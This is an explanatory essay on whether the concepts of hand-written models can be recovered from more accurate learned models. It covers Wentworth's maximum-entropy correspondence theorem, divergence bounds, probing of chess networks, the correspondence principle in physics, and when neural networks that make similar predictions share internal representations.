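# Whether human concepts can be recovered from a more accurate learned model

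## What does it mean for a concept to be recoverable from a model?

A predictive model assigns probabilities to things that may happen. For many subjects, people have both a model they wrote by hand and understand, and one that a computer learned from data. The learned model predicts better, but nobody can read it. Concept recovery is the study of whether, and in what sense, the concepts in the hand-written model are already present in the learned one. Statisticians, philosophers of science and researchers who examine the insides of neural networks have worked on parts of this problem, mostly without a common vocabulary.

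In his 2020 post *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, AI alignment theorist John Wentworth posed the problem as a company's choice between two models of the same data. Two analysts each query the company's database for the average values of certain quantities, then build a model that matches those averages and assumes as little as possible beyond them. Both sets of averages are correct, but one model predicts better, so the boss plans to use it and shelve the other. However, the things the company cares about are easy to express in the less accurate model's quantities and hard to express in the more accurate model's. Suppose the company sells widgets and never wants to run out of green ones. The less accurate model has a term for green widgets sold per day, while the more accurate one may consist of averages over odd combinations of orders in which colour never appears.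 Wentworth proved a theorem about what the more accurate model's predictions must look like in such a case, but correct predictions aren't enough for a manager who wants to query that model about green widgets.

### Legible models and better models

A legible model is a predictive model whose parts a person can read and name. One example is the 2015 evaluation function of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *Giraffe* (2015), a study of how to learn such a function by machine, lists nine parts that programmers had written by hand. One part adds up the material on the board. Another, king safety, gives bonuses and penalties based on the number and nearness of attacking pieces, the completeness of the pawn shelter, and castling rights. The function is complicated, but a chess player can understand every part of it. It outputs a score, which one can convert to a probability of winning by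 checking how often positions with that score end in a win.

A better model is a learned model of the same data with a higher log score. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then happened. Take a group of positions from which White wins eight games in ten, and suppose the legible model gives White a 60% chance in all of them. It earns ln 0.6 = −0.511 for each win and ln 0.4 = −0.916 for each game that White fails to win, so its log score is

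0.8 × (−0.511) + 0.2 × (−0.916) = −0.592.

A model that gives White 80% scores 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.500, which is higher and so better. A model that gives White 95% scores −0.640, worse than either, because each of the two failures in ten scores almost −3. The log score therefore rewards accurate probabilities and penalizes overconfidence. Because it is an average, a model with a better score may still do worse on some types of position. The score also doesn't show how a model arrives at its probabilities.

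### Data features and internal features

A concept, as used here, is a distinction that people draw and can label. A chess player, for example, can look at a board and label White's king "exposed" or "safe". An ontology is the set of variables in which a model describes the world. Stockfish's ontology in 2015 included material and king safety. Knowing that a model predicts well does not tell us which ontology it has. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from two agents who make the same predictions about everything observable but may explain their observations with different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model posits. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar point about rival scientific theories.

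A neural network turns its input into its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called its activations. The word "feature" can be confusing because researchers use it both for properties of the data and for patterns in the activations.

In statistics, and in Wentworth's post, a feature is a function of the data, such as the number of green widgets sold in a day or the number of enemy pieces near White's king. One can calculate a data feature without a network, and one can impose a constraint that requires a model to give the feature its true average. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, usually use "feature" to mean a pattern in a network's activations, such as a single unit or a direction (a weighted sum of many units). An internal feature belongs to one network, and another network trained on the same data may have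 nothing like it.

The claim that a network "has the king-safety feature" is ambiguous. It can mean that the network's predictions are right on average when the king is exposed, or that activation along some direction in one of its layers rises and falls with the king's exposure. Evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other. Wentworth acknowledged this in *A correspondence theorem*, a post from the month before the two-analysts story, where he wrote that his maximum-entropy result does not really bear on the "internal structure" of the models. Such ambiguity is common. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that machine-learning researchers remain vague about what it means to represent a human concept, and so offer anecdotes when they should offer testable hypotheses.

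### Implied, decodable, used

We can distinguish three grades of recoverability. A concept is implied if the model's predictions already satisfy its constraint. It is decodable if a simple readout computes it from the activations. It is used if changing the matching internal feature changes the output in the direction we would expect from the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation into similar levels: information, usable information, and information that a system uses. The lowest of these levels is very permissive (a person's heart rate represents their excitement), but it still concerns internal states, whereas the implied grade concerns only outputs.

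The grades can differ widely, as king safety in chess shows. If White's king is exposed in 20% of the positions in a large collection, and White loses 60% of those games, then the data feature "White's king is exposed and White loses" has a true average of 12%. A network satisfies the constraint if its predictions, averaged over the collection, also give that combination a probability of 12%. This is equivalent to predicting an average losing chance of 60% across the exposed-king positions. Anyone can check this without looking at the network's internals.

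A network could pass that check and contain no usable trace of the concept. Suppose it works entirely by spotting concrete threats, such as mate on a particular square or the imminent loss of a rook. If it gets White's chances right in each position, its average will be right over any group of positions, including those with an exposed king. Its average will also be right over positions with an odd number of pieces on dark squares, a group people have no word for. The average can even be right when the individual predictions are wrong, if their errors cancel. For example, the network might predict a 90% chance of losing in half of the exposed-king positions and 30% in the other half. Implying a concept is a real achievement for a model's predictions, but it is very weak evidence about how the model works internally.

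To test whether a concept is decodable, a researcher labels many positions by whether the king is exposed or safe, records the network's activations on each, and trains a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did this for a program that plays the board game Hex, with a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer and a random control. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe needs to be this simple because the board itself determines whether the king is exposed, so a powerful enough program could work it out from the raw input. Baker and colleagues give the example of vision, where the signals leaving the retina contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them further before a linear readout can extract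 it. A simple probe's success is therefore evidence that the network has put the information in a convenient form.

The threat-spotting network might incidentally encode king exposure by counting attackers around the king in an early layer, as a step towards finding mates. A probe could then read off exposure easily even though the later layers don't use that direction. Baker and colleagues allow for a state like this, which is relevant and easy to decode but plays no causal role. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a case of the general pattern, in which the networks it tested met several criteria for having concepts but failed the causal ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for king safety and many other concepts in a network that had learned chess only by playing itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), they likewise warn that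 their probes measure correlation, not causation.

A probe can also detect a property that is only correlated with the intended concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a sentence is true. They did badly on negated sentences, even when their training included other negated examples, which suggests that they had found something that merely correlated with truth in the training set. In chess, a probe meant to detect "White's king is exposed" could instead detect "White has not castled", which might give the same answer in most of the positions studied but mislead a researcher in the rest.

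To test whether the network uses the concept, a researcher keeps the board position the same and shifts the activations along the direction the probe found, as if White's king were more exposed. If the network uses the concept, White's predicted chances should fall. A small fall would still be consistent with use, since the network may give less weight to an exposed king than most players do. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a concept in AlphaZero that conflicts with king safety, with example positions in which White pushes the pawns in front of its king or leaves the king in the centre.

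A concept can meet a later grade without meeting an earlier one, as Baker and colleagues say of their own levels. For example, a network could represent the king's exposure cleanly along a single direction and adjust its predictions the right way in response, but still overrate exposure, predicting a loss in 75% of the exposed-king positions when the true figure is 60%. King safety would then be decodable and used, but not implied.

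### The correspondence principle and Egan's law

The expectation that old concepts should appear in better models is older than neural networks, and its best-known form is the correspondence principle in physics. Physicists commonly take this principle to require that quantum mechanics recover the results of classical mechanics wherever classical mechanics works, for instance for large masses and large orbits. Niels Bohr, who introduced the principle, meant something narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr’s Correspondence Principle*, scholars still dispute which relation between the two theories he meant. On one reading, each permitted jump of an electron between states matches one harmonic of its classical motion. When his colleague Léon Rosenfeld suggested the common interpretation to him, Bohr protested that it was not a principle, only "an obvious requirement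 for the theory".

In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post held that any acceptable new theory should account for its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into it under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor well. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes this as S* = T(L|Q), where S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that restricts L to the old theory's domain, and T is a translation between the two vocabularies. Special relativity fits this pattern. It gives kinetic energy as ½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c² + …), where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the correction to the classical ½mv² is less than one part in a hundred million.

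Post thought that the previous three centuries of physics and chemistry offered only one counterexample to the principle, quantum mechanics, and he considered this a fault in quantum mechanics rather than in the principle. Hartmann considers the principle too strong and replaces it with seven relations that may hold between successive theories. One of the weaker relations is numerical agreement. Bohr's early model of the atom, in which electrons travel in orbits, and the later quantum mechanics, which starts from very different assumptions, give approximately the same spectrum for hydrogen. This is the counterpart in physics of an implied concept, since quantum mechanics reproduces the numbers without the orbits. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, notes that when critics point out that scientific terms change their meaning, defenders of the principle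 tend to fall back on this kind of agreement and require only that well-confirmed equations and constants survive. Shaffer finds no adequate justification for the principle as a rule that scientists ought to follow.

Wentworth calls the idea Egan's law, after the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's line that it all adds up to normality, which *Egan's law* traces to his novel *Quarantine*. Wentworth states the law as a requirement that new models reproduce old ones to the extent that the old ones match reality. As a claim about predictions, this is hard to deny, since a new model that fails where the old one succeeded can obviously be improved. *Adding up to normality* reads the law more strictly, as saying that every true sentence of ordinary language has a true counterpart in the new theory, and doubts that the idea is coherent. Wentworth also hopes for more than matching predictions. In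 *A correspondence theorem*, he wants to be able to conclude that any model that predicts his surroundings well enough has some structure corresponding to his notion of a flower, which doesn't follow from Egan's law alone.

The history of science shows why, because theories have lost concepts while their successors kept the successful predictions. In the early nineteenth century Augustin-Jean Fresnel found equations for how light reflects and refracts, and he understood light as vibrations in the ether, a material medium that fills space. The equations survive in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and, as Votsis explains in *Structural Realism Continuity and its Limits*, they never needed Fresnel's picture of what light is. (Philosophers often tell this story as if Maxwell had dropped the ether himself. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, calls that history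 badly distorted: the ether outlasted Maxwell and went only after Einstein.)

Phlogiston is a more instructive case, because part of the old theory survived. Chemists once held that burning things release a substance by that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), their theory classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one type of process and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory abolished the substance but kept the grouping, including the distinction between burning and smelting. Whether a concept counts as lost can thus depend on whether one asks about the entity people posited or the distinction they drew with it.

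A new theory may also fail to explain something that the old one explained and that everyone still accepts as real. Philosophers call this a Kuhn-loss, after Thomas Kuhn. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, grants that one can always find some such loss and argues that the dispute is over which losses are significant. A learned model with such a loss would predict some class of cases poorly, though a good overall log score might hide this. To detect the loss in a chess network, one has to compare its predictions with the results of games in which the king was exposed. A failed search for "exposed king" among the network's activations does not reveal it.

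## What does the maximum-entropy argument prove?

The maximum-entropy argument shows that if a human constraint is true of the data, either adding it to a better model raises that model's log score, or the model's predictions already satisfy it and so imply the concept. Wentworth proved this for pairs of maximum-entropy models. Older results in statistics extend it to almost any model that assigns probabilities. They also limit the error in the model's average for a concept when adding the constraint would improve the score only slightly.

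### Jaynes's widget problem

The physicist E. T. Jaynes championed the principle of maximum entropy. *Honesty in Inference* (American Scientist, 2004) explains that, of all the probability distributions that agree with what one knows, the best is the one that leaves the most uncertainty, because it implies nothing more. Jaynes illustrated the principle with a factory that makes widgets in three colours. In Wentworth's version, from *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, the factory sold an average of 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets a day over the past year, and the company wants a probability for every possible set of orders tomorrow.

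The averages alone don't settle the question. Sales of exactly 40 green widgets every day would fit them, and so would 80 on half the days and none on the rest. But each of these patterns adds a claim for which the company has no evidence. Entropy measures how much a distribution leaves open:

entropy = −Σ P(x) ln P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, which is one bit, and a coin that is certain to land heads has an entropy of zero. Jaynes's rule is to pick, from all the distributions with the right averages, the one with the highest entropy. If green orders can be any whole number from zero up, the rule gives n green orders a probability of (1/41) × (40/41)ⁿ. The company can now answer questions that the average could not answer. For example, the chance of more than 100 green orders tomorrow is about 8%.

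The general solution has a simple form. Write f(x) for the list of data features and μ for the list of their true averages. The maximum-entropy model is

P(x) = exp(λ·(f(x) − μ)) / Z.

Here λ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and λ·(f(x) − μ) is the weighted sum of the features' deviations from their averages. Z is the sum of exp(λ·(f(x) − μ)) over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

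The right weights minimize Z. As the weight of one feature increases, ln Z changes at a rate equal to the model's average for that feature minus the true average. At the minimum this rate is zero for every feature, so the model's averages all equal the true ones.

Some constraints leave the maximum-entropy distribution unchanged. *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a retelling of the widget problem, starts from a uniform distribution that gives an average of 49.5 yellow orders a day. In the simplest case of an implied constraint, the manager then learns that the average is 49.5, and the distribution stays the same.

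### The proof

The legible model, M1, has data features f1, and the better model, M2, has data features f2. Both are maximum-entropy models that use correct averages. M′ is the maximum-entropy model that has both sets of features. Wentworth compares M′ with M2 in three steps.

The first step is to find the log score of a maximum-entropy model. The logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome x is λ·(f(x) − μ) − ln Z. Averaged over the data, f(x) − μ is zero, because μ is the true average of f. Only the last term remains:

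log score = −ln Z.

A smaller Z therefore means a better model. The same calculation shows that the log score is minus the model's own entropy. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) points out that this is true of maximum-entropy models but not of models in general.

The second step compares the two values of Z. Z′, the value for the combined model, is the minimum of an expression over the weights λ1 and λ2 together. Z2 is the minimum of the same expression over λ2 alone, with λ1 fixed at zero. A minimum over a larger set of choices cannot be higher, so Z′ ≤ Z2, and the combined model scores at least as well as M2.

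The third step covers the case where the two scores are equal. Setting λ1 to zero then achieves the combined minimum. If only one choice of weights achieves that minimum, λ1 must be zero in the combined model, so M′ and M2 are the same model. M′ gives the features f1 their true averages by construction, so M2 does too.

Wentworth assumes in the last step that the best weights are unique. Sometimes they are not, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. For example, a model of the weather on two days might have the features "same weather on both days" and "both days wet". If one adds "both days dry", any weight on the new feature can be cancelled by adjusting the other two, so infinitely many sets of weights describe the same distribution. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995) proved in *Inducing Features of Random Fields* that the best distribution is unique even when the weights are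 not, so if M2 ties with M′, they must be the same distribution. Their proof also covers the case in which a weight has to go to infinity, for instance because some combination of events never happens in the data.

### An example with two days of rain

Suppose that in some town two consecutive days are both wet with probability 0.5, both dry with probability 0.3, wet then dry with probability 0.1, and dry then wet with probability 0.1. The legible data feature is "day 1 is wet", which has a true average of 0.6. The table gives four maximum-entropy models of the town's weather, with log scores in bits.

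| | Truth | "Day 1 wet" | "Same weather" | "Same weather" and "day 1 wet" | "Same weather" and "both wet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Dry, dry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Wet, dry | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Dry, wet | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Chance that day 1 is wet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log score | −1.685 | −1.971 | −1.722 | −1.693 | −1.685 |

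First, to illustrate the theorem's "improve" branch, let M2 be the model whose only feature is "same weather", which has a true average of 0.8. Its log score is −1.722 bits, well above the legible model's −1.971. However, M2 cannot distinguish wet days from dry ones, so it gives day 1 a 50% chance of rain. Adding the legible feature with its best weight, ln 1.5 (about 0.405), lowers Z from 3.299 to 3.233 and raises the log score to −1.693 bits. It also corrects the chance of rain on day 1.

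Now let M2 have the features "same weather" and "both wet". It scores −1.685, the highest possible score on this data, because its probabilities are the true ones. It has no feature for day 1, but it gives rain on day 1 a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The legible feature has zero weight in the combined model, so adding it changes nothing.

The pair of features with the best score is "same weather" and "both wet". *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) derives the general rule that the best features to constrain are those that give the maximum-entropy model the lowest entropy. The rule does not take legibility into account. In this town, it selects a model that omits the legible feature but still gets that feature's average exactly right.

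### Models that were not built by maximum entropy

A neural network is not a maximum-entropy model with a known list of features, so Wentworth's proof doesn't directly apply to one. The argument nonetheless survives. Let Q be any distribution that gives some probability to everything that can happen, and let f be a data feature. Multiply each of Q's probabilities by exp(λf(x)), then divide by whatever number makes them add up to one again. With a positive λ, outcomes with a high f become more likely. The log score changes by

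G(λ) = λ × (true average of f) − ln(Q's average of exp(λf)).

At λ = 0 the reweighted model is the same as Q, so the gain G is zero. The slope of G there is the true average of f minus Q's average of f. If Q's average is too low, a small positive λ improves the log score, and if it is too high, a small negative λ does. There is nothing to gain only when Q's average is already correct. Della Pietra and colleagues proved this and also proved that G has a single peak, at the λ that makes the reweighted model's average correct.

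This version doesn't depend on how Q was built, so the better model can be a large network that nobody understands, as long as it assigns probabilities to the data. A related version covers classifiers, which predict a label from an input, and researchers have tested it on real classifiers. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same reweighting to correct a model that gets known averages wrong.

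Starting from Q also removes a weakness of plain maximum entropy, whose result depends on which outcomes one treats as equally likely at the start. The retelling of the widget problem gives the example of two people who study the same die. One records the number rolled, and the other records only whether it was a six. If both start from a uniform distribution, the first gives a six a probability of 1/6 and the second gives it 1/2. Two analysts with different starting distributions would have to agree on one before they could build the combined model in Wentworth's proof. Reweighting starts from the better model instead.

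Della Pietra and colleagues used the method to model English spelling. They began with a model in which all strings of a given length were equally likely, and at each step their program added the feature with the largest gain, meaning the largest value G can reach. The first feature it chose was that a character is a lower-case letter. The best weight was 1.944, which makes a string with a lower-case letter in a given position about seven times as likely as the same string with another kind of character there. Random strings from this model included "xevo" and "ijjiir". The first thousand features included the endings "-ly" and "-ing", and with all thousand the model produced strings such as "homes", "thing" and "reaser".

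The search for a better log score found some human concepts by itself, such as "-ly" and "-ing", which grammarians have names for. However, the program considered only features it could build from simple properties of neighbouring characters. Its results therefore show that some human concepts have large gains, but not that the features with the largest gains are usually human concepts.

### How wrong can the concept's average be?

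In practice, the difference between the theorem's two branches is a matter of degree. A human constraint might improve the better model only slightly, and it would then be useful to know how wrong the concept's average could have been.

The answer comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

If the data come from P, this is the log score that one loses by predicting with Q instead of P. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated it like a squared distance, although it is not a true distance (KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ). On this picture M′ is the projection of M2 onto the set of distributions that satisfy the constraint, or in other words the nearest point in that set. For any finite list of constraints, Csiszar's analogue of Pythagoras'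 theorem then says that every distribution P in the set, provided its divergence from M2 is finite, obeys

KL(P‖M2) = KL(P‖M′) + KL(M′‖M2).

The true distribution satisfies the constraint, so we can substitute it for P. The left side is then M2's shortfall from a perfect log score, and the first term on the right is the shortfall that remains after the correction. The gain is the difference between them, which equals KL(M′‖M2). For the "same weather" model, the equation is 0.036 = 0.007 + 0.029 bits.

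The formula also applies to Wentworth's combined model. Csiszar proved that projecting onto one set of constraints and then onto a smaller set inside it gives the same result as projecting directly onto the smaller set. So building M′ from scratch with both sets of features gives the same model as starting from M2 and adding the legible ones, as long as the old constraints still hold.

Della Pietra and colleagues give a formula for the gain from adding a yes-or-no feature and adjusting only its weight. The gain is the divergence between two coin flips, one with the feature's true probability and the other with the model's. For rain on day 1, the true probability is 0.6 and the model's is 0.5, so the gain is 0.029 bits, or 0.0201 in natural logarithms. One can therefore calculate the gain from a concept without building the corrected model.

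Pinsker's inequality, which Csiszar also uses, turns the gain into a limit on the error. It says that the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions add up to at most √(2 KL), with KL in natural logarithms. The probability of any single event can differ by at most half of that total, so

error in the average of a yes-or-no feature ≤ √(gain / 2).

For the "same weather" model, the error can be at most √(0.0201/2) = 0.1003, and the actual error is 0.1. If adding a concept can gain no more than 0.0002, the model's average for that concept must be within one percentage point of the true average.

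An error of one percentage point can still be large for a rare event. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 2%. Adding the constraint would produce a gain of only about 0.003 nats, even though the model's probability is twice the true frequency. A company that cares mainly about rare failures should therefore not take a small gain as evidence that the model predicts them accurately.

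The limit also fails for features with no maximum. Suppose a model is correct about green widgets, except that it assigns a probability of one in ten thousand to an order of 100,000. Its predicted average rises from 40 a day to about 50, and its log score falls by roughly 0.0001. The constraint on green widgets could improve the log score by no more than that, even though the average is off by a quarter. A manager who planned her stock around this average would buy too much every day.

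### Better models can lack a concept, or lose it

Wentworth's story assumes that M2 predicts better than M1, but his proof never uses that assumption. The proof compares M2 only with the combined model, so it would work just as well if M2 were the worse of the two. Suppose the roles in the rain example were swapped, so that "same weather" was the human concept. Adding it to the model that has only "day 1 wet" would raise the score from −1.971 to −1.693.

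A high log score alone is therefore no reason to expect a model to imply a particular human concept. The "same weather" model easily beats the legible model but is wrong about the one thing the legible model gets right. The reason to expect a model to imply a concept is that nobody can improve the model by adding that concept. This condition is much stronger than beating the legible model, and one has to check it separately for each concept.

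Adding true information can improve a model's score and still make a concept's average worse, even one the model used to get right. In a second imaginary town, both days are wet with probability 0.4, both are dry with probability 0.4, and the two mixed cases have probability 0.1 each. A model with no features gives every case 0.25. It scores −2 bits, but it correctly gives day 1 a 50% chance of rain. If we add the true constraint that both days are wet 40% of the time, maximum entropy spreads the other 60% evenly, giving each remaining case 0.2. The score rises to −1.922, but the chance of rain on day 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is wrong. The theorem still applies to the new model, and adding the constraint that day 1 is wet 50% of the time raises the score again, to −1.861.

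In the comments on his post, Wentworth gives a similar example about what happens when a model receives new information. The standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve, has a fourth moment (the average of x⁴) of 3. Adding an explicit constraint that the fourth moment is 3 does not change the distribution. The versions with and without this constraint make identical predictions, but they respond differently to a further constraint. Wentworth suggests setting the sixth moment to 2. Only the version with the explicit constraint must then keep its fourth moment at 3.

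The example's sixth moment of 2 is a harmless mistake. A distribution with a variance of 1 and a fourth moment of 3 must have a sixth moment of at least 9, so no distribution can meet all three constraints. The example works with a sixth moment of 12, which is still below the bell curve's 15. Without the explicit constraint on the fourth moment, that moment then falls below 3.

The widget company could face the same problem. Its better model may imply 40 green widgets a day this year. If the analysts then update the model on a new average that has nothing to do with colour, that figure may change, although nobody has learned anything new about green widgets. To prevent this, they would have to add the figure to the model as a constraint, even though this would not change today's predictions.

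### When the averages come from a sample

The theorem assumes that the human constraint is exactly true. Wentworth justifies this by assuming enough data for the observed averages to equal the true ones. With less data, adding a human constraint can make a good model worse.

In the first town, where the model is already perfect, suppose an analyst has only ten independent pairs of days, and day 1 was wet in four of them. This happens in about 11% of such samples. If the analyst lowers the model's average from 0.6 to 0.4 to match the sample, its log score falls from −1.685 to −1.802, which is worse than the score of the model that had only "same weather".

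A reader of the widget retelling objects on principle to using a past average as the expected value for the future. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from repeated trials, gives a 58% chance of rain after six wet days in ten, rather than the past average of 60%. The two figures converge as the data grow, so the objection matters most for small samples.

In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) studied the problem in models of where birds live, using between 198 and 1,850 sightings for each of four species from the North American Breeding Bird Survey. The models matched the averages of seven variables, such as elevation, rainfall and temperature, where people had seen the bird. Richer versions also matched squares and products of these variables. The researchers fitted each model to part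 of the data and measured its log score on the remaining sightings. On the smallest samples of two species, the richer models overfitted heavily because the extra constraints described the few birds in the sample better than the species as a whole.

Their remedy is to require only that the model's average lie within some tolerance of the observed one. For features between 0 and 1, they prove that a suitable tolerance is

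β = √(ln(2n/δ) / 2m),

where n is the number of features, m is the number of independent observations, and δ is the chance of failure that one will accept. With one feature, 100 pairs of days and a 5% chance of failure, β is 0.136. If day 1 was wet in 60 of the 100 pairs, the "same weather" model's figure of 0.5 is close enough, and the constraint has no effect. With 1,000 pairs, β falls to 0.043 and the constraint forces a correction.

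This restores most of the theorem for real data. Their bound implies that, except with probability δ, the corrected model's true log score is no lower than the starting model's. The starting model must be fixed before the analyst looks at the sample, so the analyst needs data that the model's builders did not use. The drawback is that small errors go undetected. With 100 observations, if the constraint changes nothing, the analyst can conclude only that the model's average is roughly right.

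### An implied concept may have no place in the model

In the theorem's success case, M2 implies the legible concept, so the concept has zero weight in the combined model. The best model of the first town, for example, has two parameters, one for "same weather" and one for "both wet". A person who looked through them would not find "day 1 is wet" and would have to add up the model's predictions to get the figure of 0.6.

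Adding up four possible outcomes is quick, but a realistic model may have far too many for this. Della Pietra and colleagues had this problem with their spelling model, so they had to estimate its averages by generating random strings and counting. The widget company could likewise use its better model to simulate several thousand days of orders and count the green widgets in each. This works if the model's output is a list of orders in which someone can recognise a green widget. The manager could learn from the counts how many green widgets to stock, but not why the model predicts that number.

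The theorem requires little of a model's internal workings. Della Pietra and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model in which each training example has its own feature that detects only that example. With suitable weights, the model reproduces the frequencies in the training data almost exactly, so its average for any concept anyone could define is nearly right on that data. But the model is only a lookup table and fails on anything new.

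A commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether the combined model's use of M2's strange ontology would still be a problem. Wentworth replied that, roughly speaking, the combined model contains the legible features, explicitly or implicitly, and that the legible ontology is still "a subset" of M2's. But he added that data features are an imperfect stand-in for causal structure, which is closer to what people mean by an ontology. The company can learn from a list of correct averages how many green widgets customers order on days when the price is low, but not what would happen if it cut the price, because the low prices in the database may have coincided with something else, such as a holiday.

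The theorem also requires a concept that one can calculate from the data, such as whether a day is wet or a king is exposed. If a database records only orders, one cannot calculate from it whether a customer is annoyed, so there is no true average for a model to match. Many of the concepts people care about likewise describe something the data does not record directly, and those require theorems about latent variables.

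## Must two models that predict alike share internal concepts?

Two models can make exactly the same predictions without sharing a latent variable. In the first imaginary town of the previous section, two consecutive days are both wet with probability 0.5, both dry with probability 0.3, and mixed with probability 0.1 for each order. One forecaster's model has wet spells, which cover 7 in 15 pairs of days and bring rain on both days. Outside them, each day independently has a 25% chance of rain. A second forecaster's model has dry spells, which cover 28% of pairs and bring no rain. Outside them, each day independently has a 5/6 chance of rain. Both models reproduce all four probabilities, so no record of such pairs could be evidence for one over the other.

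Yet neither forecaster can work out the other's variable from their own. A yes-or-no variable that is true 28% of the time can determine only variables that are true 0%, 28%, 72% or 100% of the time, and wet spells occur 47% of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine's 1975 paper on empirically equivalent theories with making this problem well known. They point out that people seem to overcome it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before hearing it. Shared concepts are therefore common in practice, and the theoretical question is when they are guaranteed. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that some AI systems are more legible than others with the same input-output behaviour, and suggests that mathematicians could take advantage of this by designing training methods that learn the same task in a more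 legible way.

### Networks with identical outputs

The two forecasters could use any latent variable. Neural networks are more constrained, because many of them turn activations into probabilities in the same way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. A network of this type turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), the activations of its last layer. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for every possible output y, such as an image class or the next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

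If two such networks give identical probabilities, their last layers must be closely related. Pick any output y₀ as a reference. Then

ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side depends only on the network's predictions, so the right side must have the same value in both networks. With M suitable choices of y, this gives M linear equations, which one can solve for the first network's activations in terms of the second's:

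f(x) = A f′(x),

where A is a fixed table of weights that doesn't depend on the input. The solution exists only if the outputs are varied enough for the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to span all M dimensions. Large language models meet this diversity condition easily. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), while the size of its last layer is in the thousands at most.

If two networks make identical predictions and a linear probe decodes a concept from one network's last layer, combining the probe's weights with the linear map A gives a linear probe that decodes the same concept from the other network's last layer. The concept is therefore linearly decodable from both last layers or from neither. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

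The results so far show only that networks agree with each other. Other theorems are meant to connect networks to concepts by assuming that hidden concepts generated the data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden variables generate text and that a language model learns to predict the next token. If the diversity condition holds and the text almost completely determines the hidden variables, the model's activations are a weighted sum of each concept's log probabilities given the text, plus a constant. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts of any type can be identified when the classes in the data are diverse enough. Even if the classes as a whole are not diverse enough, comparing some of them can still identify some of the concepts.

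Theorems like these recover the variables that generated the data. Treating those variables as people's concepts is a further assumption, and it isn't safe in general, because wet spells and dry spells could each have generated the same weather.

### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks will hardly ever make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that approximate agreement does not guarantee similar internal representations. Two networks can have last layers that are far from linearly related even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is arbitrarily small.

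The construction starts with a network that sorts images into classes. Each class y has a vector g(y). These vectors have the same length but different directions, and the network places each image closest in direction to its class's vector. Shuffling the classes among these directions gives a second network, in which each image moves with its class and keeps the same angle to that class's vector. Both networks rank the same class first for every image, but they rank the remaining classes differently. For a photograph of a truck, the first might give "car" a higher probability than "horse", and the second might do the reverse.

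Lengthening all the class vectors pushes the probability of the first choice towards one, so the disagreement over the runners-up involves smaller and smaller probabilities. The divergence weights each disagreement by its probability, so it shrinks towards zero. But the images haven't moved, and the two last layers are as different as before. In a numerical version, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the vectors from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity between the last layers, measured on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

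The log score's insensitivity to rare events matters here because the rare outputs carry the information about how the network arranges its classes.

Even if two networks arrange their class clusters differently, each class has its own cluster in both, so a lookup table that pairs up the clusters would translate between them. Broader concepts that cover several classes may be harder to find. For example, if the last layer has two dimensions and the clusters form a ring, a linear probe can only cut the ring into two arcs. It can detect "motor vehicle" in a network that puts trucks next to cars, but not in one where other classes separate them on both sides.

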